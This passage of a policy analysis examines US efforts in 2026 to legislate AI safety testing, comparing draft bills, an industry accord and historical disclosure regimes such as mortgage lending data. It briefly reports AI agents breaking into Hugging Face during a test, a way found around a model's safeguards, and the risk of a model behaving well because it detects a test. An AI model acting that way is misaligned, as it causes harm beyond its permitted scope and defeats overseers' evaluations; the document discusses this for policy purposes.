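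The incident also exposed a gap in laws that apply only when a company releases a model. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before any customer was involved. Later proposals focused more on models that companies use internally. Because a test can itself cause damage, a law that required testing before internal use would also have to set security standards for the tests.

Pressure for government action also came from the AI industry and Congress. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The Framework (2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a package on 21 July that included safety testing before release.

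The shift in Washington began before the break-in. Bullock dates the White House's change of mind to April, and most of the FRONTIER Act came from the June draft. The break-in seems to have sped up the shift and made it easier for Republicans to put their names to safety bills. It was a much smaller disaster than Bhopal and others that led to earlier disclosure laws. Nobody died, and most voters had probably never heard of Hugging Face.

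### The Senate talks stall and six companies sign an accord

In early September Congress appeared close to acting. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) described a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a duty is flexible, because what counts as reasonable can change as the technology does, but it also leaves companies unsure what will satisfy officials.

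The draft would also have overridden state laws, and opponents organised quickly. On 16 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders, signed by groups including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. The signatories wanted binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The same day Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately.

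*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on the text, so "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", meaning that a committee could not amend and vote on a bill until the period between the election and the start of the new Congress. That day he also objected to a bill by Warner that would have given the government 45 days of access to new models before release, compared with up to 30 under the June order.

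The six companies signed their accord with the White House on the same day, promising internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors.

The accord goes beyond current state law in one respect, because it commits developers to hire outside auditors, which no state will require before 2028. It also includes Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code. But it contains no penalties. The government could try to treat a broken public promise as deception under consumer-protection law, though it would have to show that the promise was specific enough to break and that it mattered to customers. Outsiders can easily check whether a developer hired an auditor, but it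 is much harder for them to establish whether the auditor saw enough to reach a sound conclusion.

### Three bills in December

After the midterms, members of Congress proposed much stricter rules. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed within two weeks. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues of the AI newsletter Transformer. An independent verification organization is a private body that the government licenses or certifies to audit developers.

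| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Condition for release | Meet safety standards set by government | Get the government's approval | No binding federal safety standards |
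| Who can block a release | The commerce secretary | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The MONITOR Act would create a true licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the administration already does. An understaffed regulator could then delay every release. Under the SAFE draft, the government would need enough skilled evaluators to work inside every major developer. These evaluators would see far more than a visiting auditor, but after a year or two in the same offices they might adopt the company's views. Private auditors also have a reason to be lenient if developers can choose and pay them.

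The SAFE draft also goes further than testing. It would let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require companies to keep humans overseeing their research, a requirement that could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have a clearer legal claim to compensation.

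Most of the SAFE draft would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If Congress passed it in June 2027, developers would not face the main duties until December 2028, nearly a year after Illinois's audits begin. Hashim and colleagues call the draft the strongest of the three but consider the delay its biggest problem. Evaluators need time to recruit staff and write standards, but Congress could introduce simpler duties, such as incident reporting, much sooner.

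None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which appeals to safety groups but makes Republican support harder to win. Obernolte had led the original FRONTIER Act but was not formally a sponsor of the revised one, although Trahan said she was still talking with him. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of any of the three, said she wanted to let Utah and other states set their own safeguards. The bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

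### Do voluntary promises prepare the way for law or forestall it?

In 2000 the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett proposed that companies regulate themselves to prevent legislation. In their theory, people who want a law must first spend time and money organising. If companies voluntarily give them enough of what they want, the rest is no longer worth the effort of organising.

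Suppose a testing law would bring the public $1 billion in benefits and cost developers $500 million. Campaigning for the law would cost the public $300 million, leaving it $700 million better off if the law passed. Now suppose developers adopt a voluntary scheme that costs them $375 million and brings the public $750 million in benefits. A law would then add only $250 million in benefits, less than the $300 million cost of the campaign, so nobody campaigns for it. Developers save $125 million, and the public is $50 million better off than if it had campaigned for the law and won.

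What developers offer depends on how serious the threat of a public campaign is. If organising cost the public only $100 million, perhaps because an incident had already angered people, developers would have to offer benefits worth at least $900 million to prevent a campaign. If organising cost more than $1 billion, they could safely offer nothing.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the idea on American factories' releases of toxic chemicals. Releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which suggests that factories responded to the threat of regulation. But those states may differ in other ways, such as having more customers who avoid polluters, so the pattern does not prove that the threat caused the decline.

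The September accord fits part of this theory. Companies signed it two weeks after news of a Senate draft that would have let officials block models. But in the theory, companies deliver the benefit before the public decides whether to organise, as when a factory installs a filter that it is unlikely to remove later. AI developers have only promised to act. If the public relaxes and the audits turn out to be superficial, developers will have avoided a law while giving up very little.

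The accord probably did not cause the Senate talks to fail, because Everett and Gold had reported the standstill before dawn on the day of the signing, though senators might have known the accord was coming. The accord has not stopped members of Congress from proposing stricter bills, but proposing a bill is much easier than passing one.

Earlier promises had mixed results. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test models internally and externally before release. Biden's order followed three months later, but Congress passed no law. Safety frameworks had more lasting influence. A few developers began publishing them voluntarily in 2023, and California made them compulsory in 2025. They were easier for legislators to require because the largest companies already had them.

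The same could happen with audits, since a developer that has already hired an auditor loses less from a law requiring one. Senator Schiff made a related argument in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He welcomed the suggestion of independent monitors inside AI companies but said legislation was needed to require them for all.

Companies can also use a weak law to forestall a strong one. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, might make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model, and could head off stricter rules later. Anthropic might reply that a modest law with a chance of passing is better than a strict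 one that has no chance. That defence would be more convincing if the draft left Congress and the states free to add to it.

### How much of the delay is industry's doing?

If the reports of calls to Trump are right, industry figures helped delay federal review in May, but only by a few weeks. No similar intervention explains why Congress has failed to pass a law. The biggest developers say they want a federal law, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported an outside audit in Illinois. Much of the industry's influence is over what a federal law would contain, above all whether it would replace state laws.

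Preemption would have made a federal bill hard to pass even without lobbyists. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, and Republicans began this Congress with 53 seats, so they needed at least seven Democrats for almost any AI bill. A bill that overrides state laws loses support from Democrats and safety groups, as the June draft did, while one that preserves them loses support from Republicans and much of the industry. Many of these opponents have principled reasons. A state legislator may fairly object to losing a law that took two years to pass, and a company to reporting the same incident under several sets of rules.

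Senate procedure magnifies any disagreement. A bill can skip committee and pass within minutes if every senator consents, but a single objection blocks that route. Bills usually go through committee, where the chair decides which ones get a vote. The chair's views therefore matter a great deal, even if Cruz, as he told Everett and Gold, wanted to move forward and was frustrated by the delay.

Committee politics may have added to the delay. Maria Cantwell is the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, but Cruz was negotiating with Klobuchar, and Cantwell released separate principles in October. Warner and Schiff each had their own bills. In the House, the sponsors of the June draft sat on the relevant committee but held no leadership posts on it, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Competing proposals are normal for a new subject, but these made it harder for supporters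 to unite behind one text. Nobody has shown that personal rivalry caused any of them to fail.

Distrust of the executive affects the strongest bills most. All three December bills would let the Commerce Department block models, and the same department forced two models off the market in June without a published standard. A legislator could worry that officials would use that power to reward friendly companies or punish critics. The June episode also supports the case for a statute, since officials already have the power in practice and a law could limit it. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer promised "due process" along with strong oversight.

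Industry opposition can also combine with the other causes. A company can sincerely support federal regulation on condition that it overrides state law, knowing that enough senators will reject that condition to block the bill. The company keeps a reputation for responsibility and faces no federal mandate. Outsiders cannot tell from its public statements whether it wanted this result. Its private comments on drafts of the bill would be better evidence, particularly if they showed whether it had ever offered to accept a compulsory federal audit that left state laws in place.

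## What has made disclosure regimes last, and could AI testing copy it?

Any testing law that gets through Congress will probably start out weak, because its sponsors will have to bargain for votes. Some weak disclosure laws have grown stronger over the decades, while others have turned into paperwork that hardly anyone reads. Fung and colleagues compared six American cases to find out why.

### Why some regimes improve and others stagnate

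Fung and colleagues looked for improvement in how many people use the information, how accurate it is, and how much of the problem it covers. A regime that never changes becomes less useful because companies find loopholes and markets change. An improving regime may still fail to reduce harm, but they thought one that does not improve was very unlikely to work for long.

In their account, the outcome depends on what disclosers and users each gain and lose. Disclosers pay to collect the data and bear the consequences of how customers, rivals and regulators use it, but they avoid penalties and may attract business. Users can make better decisions, but must first find and understand the data. The regime tends to improve when users want much more information than disclosers would willingly give, and to stagnate when users ignore the information they already have.

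Users of disclosed data often need someone else to interpret it. Suppose it takes $10,000 of an analyst's time to work out whether a bank is avoiding a neighbourhood, and the answer is worth $20 to each of 5,000 residents. No single resident would pay for the analysis, although together they would gain $100,000 from it. A community group that already has staff and members can do the work once for everybody.

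The politics of a disclosure law can therefore change after it passes. Some of those who must disclose may come to support the law because they look better than their rivals, or because they prefer it to harsher or conflicting rules. An organisation, often one with a wider purpose, may also begin to represent the people who use the information. The table gives the study's verdicts on the six cases as of 2002.

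| Regime | Law passed | More use? | More accurate? | Wider scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | 1933–34 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mortgage lending | 1975 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toxic releases | 1986 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nutrition labels | 1990 | At first, then some decline | No | Wider for allergens, narrower for supplements |
| Union finances | 1959 | No | No | Barely |
| Medical errors | Never | – | – | – |

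Company accounts had the strongest users, since large investors, stock analysts and stock exchanges all needed reliable figures and could lobby for them. Even so, improvement was slow. Until 1963 companies did not have to say which accounting policies they used, and the United States took about 40 years to create an authoritative body to set accounting standards.

Almost no organised groups used unions' financial reports. Members who wanted to see how officers spent their dues had to visit a government reading room or pay for copies by the page. In 1997 the Labor Department answered about 8,000 requests under a law that covered 13 million members, or about one request for every 1,600 members. Most users were academics or business groups. Few groups inside a union were independent enough of its officers to study the accounts on members' behalf.

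Toxic release reporting expanded despite its costs to industry. Environmental groups publicised the figures, and the Clinton administration more than doubled the number of chemicals covered and added power plants and mines. A president who disliked the programme would have had little reason to expand it. Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, but companies estimated their own releases with little outside checking.

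### How mortgage disclosure grew stronger

In the early 1970s, community groups in Chicago and other cities accused banks of redlining, or refusing to lend in poor and mostly black neighbourhoods. Senator William Proxmire, who chaired the Banking Committee, proposed making lenders publish where they made their loans. The savings and loan industry replied that the figures would serve no useful purpose, burden its members unfairly and reveal marketing information to competitors. AI developers now make a similar complaint about audits. The bill passed the Senate in 1975 by 47 votes to 45, and the House by 177 to 147.

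The 1975 law required lenders to report only the number and value of their loans in each census tract, a small area used in the national census, and to keep the figures at their offices for anyone who asked. They did not have to report applicants' race, sex or income, or the applications they refused, so a bank could turn away every black applicant in a mixed neighbourhood without the figures showing it.

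Congress strengthened the regime three times:

- In 1977 the Community Reinvestment Act required banks to meet the credit needs of the places where they operated. Regulators had to consider a bank's record when it asked to merge with another.
- In 1980 Congress created a central office where anyone could get the data.
- In 1989, while rescuing the savings and loan industry, it required lenders to report refused applications and each applicant's race, sex and income. It also covered more lenders.

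The 1977 law gave community groups a reason to study the figures. Previously they could only embarrass a bank, but now they could ask regulators to block a merger, which might be worth far more to the bank than the loans in dispute. In 1989 the Federal Reserve refused a merger on these grounds for the first time. Newspapers used the data too, most famously in a 1988 series on redlining in Atlanta.

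Banks promised community groups $8.8 billion in lending, investment and services from 1977 to 1991, and more than $1 trillion from 1992 to 2000. These were promises, and banks would have made some of the loans anyway. A wave of mergers gave them more reason to settle with the groups. But a Federal Reserve study in 2000 found that the vast majority of banks made money on this kind of lending, and some city banks came to support disclosure. The industry as a whole had opposed the 1989 changes, so most of the banks' support came after those improvements.

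### What six cases can show, and what has happened since

Six cases are too few to establish a general rule. All are American, and Fung and colleagues chose them partly for their variety and themselves judged the improvements. Only one was a proposal that failed, although many disclosure bills fail unnoticed. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because having users improves the data and better data attract users.

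Mortgage disclosure remains in force, and the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, adjusts its exemption threshold for inflation. Lenders with assets of $59 million or less are exempt from collecting data in 2026, up from $58 million in 2025. Lenders also use the data themselves, which gives them less reason to try to end disclosure. HousingWire's *Analysis shows proprietary reverse mortgages grew 118% in 2025* (2026), for example, reported on a study of these loans by the Mortgage Bankers Association, the lenders' trade body.

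Opponents have instead targeted what makes the data powerful. The *Mortgage DEI Petition*, from early 2026, challenges the collection of data on borrowers' race. In July 2026 two bank regulators proposed rewriting the rules under the Community Reinvestment Act. *Trump admin revamp of anti-redlining law targets activist groups* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proposal would adjust requirements for smaller banks and monitor which groups receive community development grants. In September House Democrats asked for more time to study its roughly 400 pages, according to *House Dems seek extended comment period on Trump CRA rewrite* (Sanneh, 2026). If the final rules reduce community groups' leverage over banks, the mortgage data could stay public but lose much of their effect.

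A newer disclosure rule has fared worse. In 2010 Congress ordered lenders to report on their loans to small businesses. The CFPB wrote a broad rule in 2023 and cut it back in May 2026. Lenders must now start complying in January 2028, with a grace period until the end of that year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. Industry groups mostly applauded the plan to narrow the rule, though Bloomberg Law's *Trump CFPB's Small Business Data Rewrite Exposes Lender Rifts* (2025) found lenders divided over it.

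According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Finalizes Revised 1071 Rule* (2026), the CFPB defended its "incremental approach" by pointing to the gradual growth of mortgage disclosure. The comparison is only partly fair. Mortgage lenders began reporting within about a year of the 1975 law, which gave community groups data they could use, but small-business lenders will not have to start until more than 17 years after Congress required it.

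The EPA has proposed cutting back rules related to toxic release reporting. One of those rules would have created the largest public database of PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals (Harvard EELP's *EPA Proposed Rollback of PFAS Database Reporting Requirements* (2026)). A February 2026 proposal would limit what companies must tell the public under chemical accident prevention rules, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*. Nutrition disclosure, by contrast, has expanded. Chain restaurants, which the 1990 law left out, now print calories on their menus.

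### Has AI had its crisis?

Disclosure laws often start with a crisis, and AI had a small one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The response looks a lot like the response to medical errors, the one case in which no law passed.

In a 1999 report, the Institute of Medicine, a respected advisory body, estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Even the lower figure exceeded the number of road deaths. The institute recommended that hospitals publicly report errors that killed or seriously injured patients. Two weeks later, 51% of people polled had heard of the report. President Clinton called for halving errors within five years, and members of Congress introduced at least seven bills.

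The agreement broke down within months, once the debate turned to details. Doctors' and hospitals' associations opposed naming individual hospitals and wanted to keep information on errors out of lawsuits, where trial lawyers wanted to use it. Patients put little pressure on Congress, partly because each error harmed one person, who often never found out. Similarly, the Senate's AI talks stalled over the text of a bill two months after the break-in. A much worse AI incident might produce a law, but the medical case suggests that alarm fades quickly unless an organised user keeps up the pressure.

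### Who would use the results?

Insurers would be ideal users of AI test results because they have money at stake and an existing lobby. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that raised $15 million in 2025, offers insurance based on a test. An auditor puts a company's AI agent through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other challenges, and the result determines the cover, according to AgentInsured, a website about AI insurance. In February 2026 the AI voice company ElevenLabs became the first to hold such a policy, AgentCertified reports.

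These audits test products that companies build with AI, such as a customer-service agent, not whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. AgentInsured's *AI Liability Insurance Market Map 2026* (2026) names Berkley, Great American and Chubb among insurers filing to exclude AI losses from their policies. An insurer that can refuse to cover a risk has little reason to lobby for better measurement of it.

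Insurers that want to cover AI are unhappy with current tests. Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, concluded in June 2026 that standard benchmarks are "not designed to predict real-world loss". Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarises its complaints. Several leading models score close to the maximum, so insurers cannot use the results to tell good risks from bad ones. Developers also train models on benchmark questions, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.

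Benchmarks also do not show whether many customers could suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims, or $100 million, and more than 20 claims would be very unlikely. If all the companies use the same model and its failures would hit them all at once, there is a 1% chance of 1,000 claims, or $10 billion. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer.

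Gallagher Re also warned that insurers cannot assess models like Mythos that developers share with only a few partners. Insurers therefore have a commercial reason to want outsiders to test such models, which is close to what safety groups want. They would have much more political influence if they asked legislators for access to the results.

Large companies that buy AI could also demand test results, but they might not campaign for a law. After the medical errors bills stalled, big employers worked through the Leapfrog Group, which had 80 companies and public bodies as members by 2000. Without waiting for government, they planned to favour hospitals that met the group's own safety standards. A bank that buys AI might do the same, and would mainly want to know whether a model leaks data or makes mistakes in the bank's own business.

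Lenders have a narrower interest. A bank that finances a developer's data centre needs the developer to keep earning, so it would want to know whether regulators are likely to block a model. Test results would therefore be useful to the bank only if bad results had consequences. If they had none, the bank could lose money if its borrower spent heavily on safety and a rival did not.

The federal government could be the most powerful user, since it buys AI and has shown that it can take models off the market. But in June 2026 it did not base its biggest decision on a systematic evaluation. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) describes how officials restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company found a way around its safeguards and alerted them. Sexton notes that officials treated OpenAI very differently, though it had a model with similar capabilities.

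### Do developers have enough reason to support testing?

Mortgage lenders at first opposed their disclosure law, and a few later supported it. In AI, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic backed Illinois's audit before it began. This is encouraging, but the audit will check each company against its own framework, so neither had to predict how it would compare with the other. Support may weaken if a law introduces a common test that some supporters could fail.

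Investors can compare companies' profits in dollars, and shoppers can compare the fat in two yoghurts. AI developers have no such common measure, so a company that does well in testing has no simple result to advertise.

AI best meets the condition that companies fear conflicting local rules. Food manufacturers joined the campaign for a national nutrition label because states were writing their own rules, and AI developers want a national law for the same reason. However, developers would gain most from a law that stopped states from regulating AI and required little in return, which the House tried to enact in 2025. A national law is also less urgent for them because the three state laws are similar.

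AI has no equivalent yet of bank mergers, which gave community groups a regular chance to use the data. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. A test result could therefore take a model out of use, but only in an emergency. A closer equivalent to the merger process would require federal agencies to consider audit findings whenever they bought a model. It would also let outside groups object to the purchase, which would give safety groups a reason to read every report.

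### Which concessions are worth making?

Supporters of a testing law can reduce opposition through its design, but most of these concessions could also make the law useless.

| Design choice | Opponents it could win over | How it could hollow out the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Size thresholds | Start-ups and their investors | Dangerous models fall below the threshold |
| Phased start dates | Companies that say they need time to prepare | The duty never starts |
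| Confidential results before public ones | Developers worried about secrets | Outside users never get the data |
| Licensed private auditors | People who distrust government testing | Developers choose lenient auditors |
| Government testers | Safety groups that distrust paid auditors | Too few staff, or political interference |
| Legal protection | Auditors and developers worried about lawsuits | They have less reason to be careful |
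| Preemption in exchange for a mandate | Developers that face several state laws | The federal duty weakens and states cannot replace it |
| Automatic updating of tests | Critics who say that laws cannot keep up with AI | Officials make the tests easier without a vote |

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), used most of these. Its size thresholds divided developers into three levels. Anyone who trained a frontier model had to publish a report on it and report serious incidents. Developers had to publish a framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit only if they had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending also needed a licensed auditor to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. A start-up could therefore grow for some time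 before it faced the heaviest duties.

Officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them. Raising them makes sense if computing becomes so cheap that harmless models exceed them. But developers also find ways to get the same abilities from less computing. Suppose a dangerous model takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and the amount needed halves every year. Two years later, a developer could train an equally capable model with 0.75 × 10^26, which is below the bill's threshold of 10^26. Officials should therefore be able to lower the thresholds too.

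The bill's start dates carried a similar danger. The largest developers would have needed a licensed auditor one year after the government licensed the first one able to take on work. The government had 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting a licence. If Congress had passed the bill in June 2027 and officials had licensed an auditor a year later, the duty would have begun in June 2029, but it would never have begun if they hadn't licensed one. A fixed date, with government testers doing the work if no auditor was ready, would give developers time without letting officials postpone the duty indefinitely.

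### Secrecy, auditors and lawsuits

Under the July bill, auditors would have sent full reports to the government, and developers would have published redacted versions within 30 days. Officials could review redactions they thought excessive. This arrangement protects secrets better than full publication and gives outsiders more information than a wholly confidential scheme. But the bill also exempted the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that journalists used in 1986 to get the hospital death rates. It also left out the whistleblower protections in the June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). If developers redacted too much and officials did not object, the public would have few other ways to find out.

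The Institute of Medicine wanted hospitals to publish their most serious errors but to report lesser ones and near misses in confidence, so that staff would admit to them. An AI law could likewise make the overall findings and any serious incidents public, and keep near misses and the details of dangerous tests confidential.

The choice between private auditors and government testers depends on which failure seems more likely. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation prefers licensed auditors because they can change their methods without waiting for Congress to rewrite technical standards. Sexton, who sees advantages in both, says government testers could use classified information more easily, but they might be slow, and a president could misuse their power over releases. Sexton also thinks CAISI would need at least $100 million a year, compared with its current $15 million.

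Fathom, the group behind the licensed-auditor idea, praised the FRONTIER Act for building "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers". But the auditors' customers would be the companies they inspect, which may prefer whoever asks the fewest questions. In the 1990s, accounting firms earned large consulting fees from companies whose accounts they checked, and Congress restricted the practice after the energy company Enron collapsed. The July bill offered some protection by letting officials order extra assessments and requiring them to revoke an auditor's licence if it approved inadequate safeguards. It would be safer still if officials assigned the auditors and paid them from a charge on developers.

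The bill also protected auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could win only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence, and an auditor who had followed the rules could not be guilty of it. Few firms would accept the work without some protection, because a single disaster could cost an auditor more than it would earn in a century. But an auditor who is safe from lawsuits and depends on developers for income has only its licence and reputation to lose. A cap on damages would limit auditors' risk while keeping some financial pressure on them to be careful.

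The July bill did not give developers the same immunity. Developers would like protection too, so a law that offered it to those that passed an audit would give them a strong reason to volunteer. But this would be bad for the public while the tests are unreliable. If a model behaved well because it detected the test, its developer could avoid paying for the damage it later did. A milder rule would let a developer use a good audit as evidence of care and leave the court to decide.

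### Preemption and tests that keep changing

The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. States would have kept their general laws, and their attorneys general could have sued developers under the federal law for up to $1 million per violation per day, a far heavier penalty than any of the three states has.

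The exchange could still go badly for supporters of testing, because states would lose their powers permanently while the federal duties depended on officials who might delay or underfund them. Congress could reduce this risk by starting preemption only when the first federal audits begin and ending it if the audits stop. Developers who want one national standard would still get it, and they would have a reason to lobby for funding for the federal regulator.

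Automatic updating addresses the complaint that AI changes too fast for legislation. Under the July bill, auditors had to explain how their methods would keep pace with new models. Officials had to revoke a licence if those methods became obsolete, and review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year. The accounting case shows why a duty to update matters. Regulators could set uniform standards from 1934 but left the job to the profession for decades.

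But frequent changes make results harder to compare, as parents in Illinois found when the state lowered its pass marks. A regulator could reduce this problem by running the old and new tests side by side for a year. Readers could then see whether a better score came from a safer model or an easier test.
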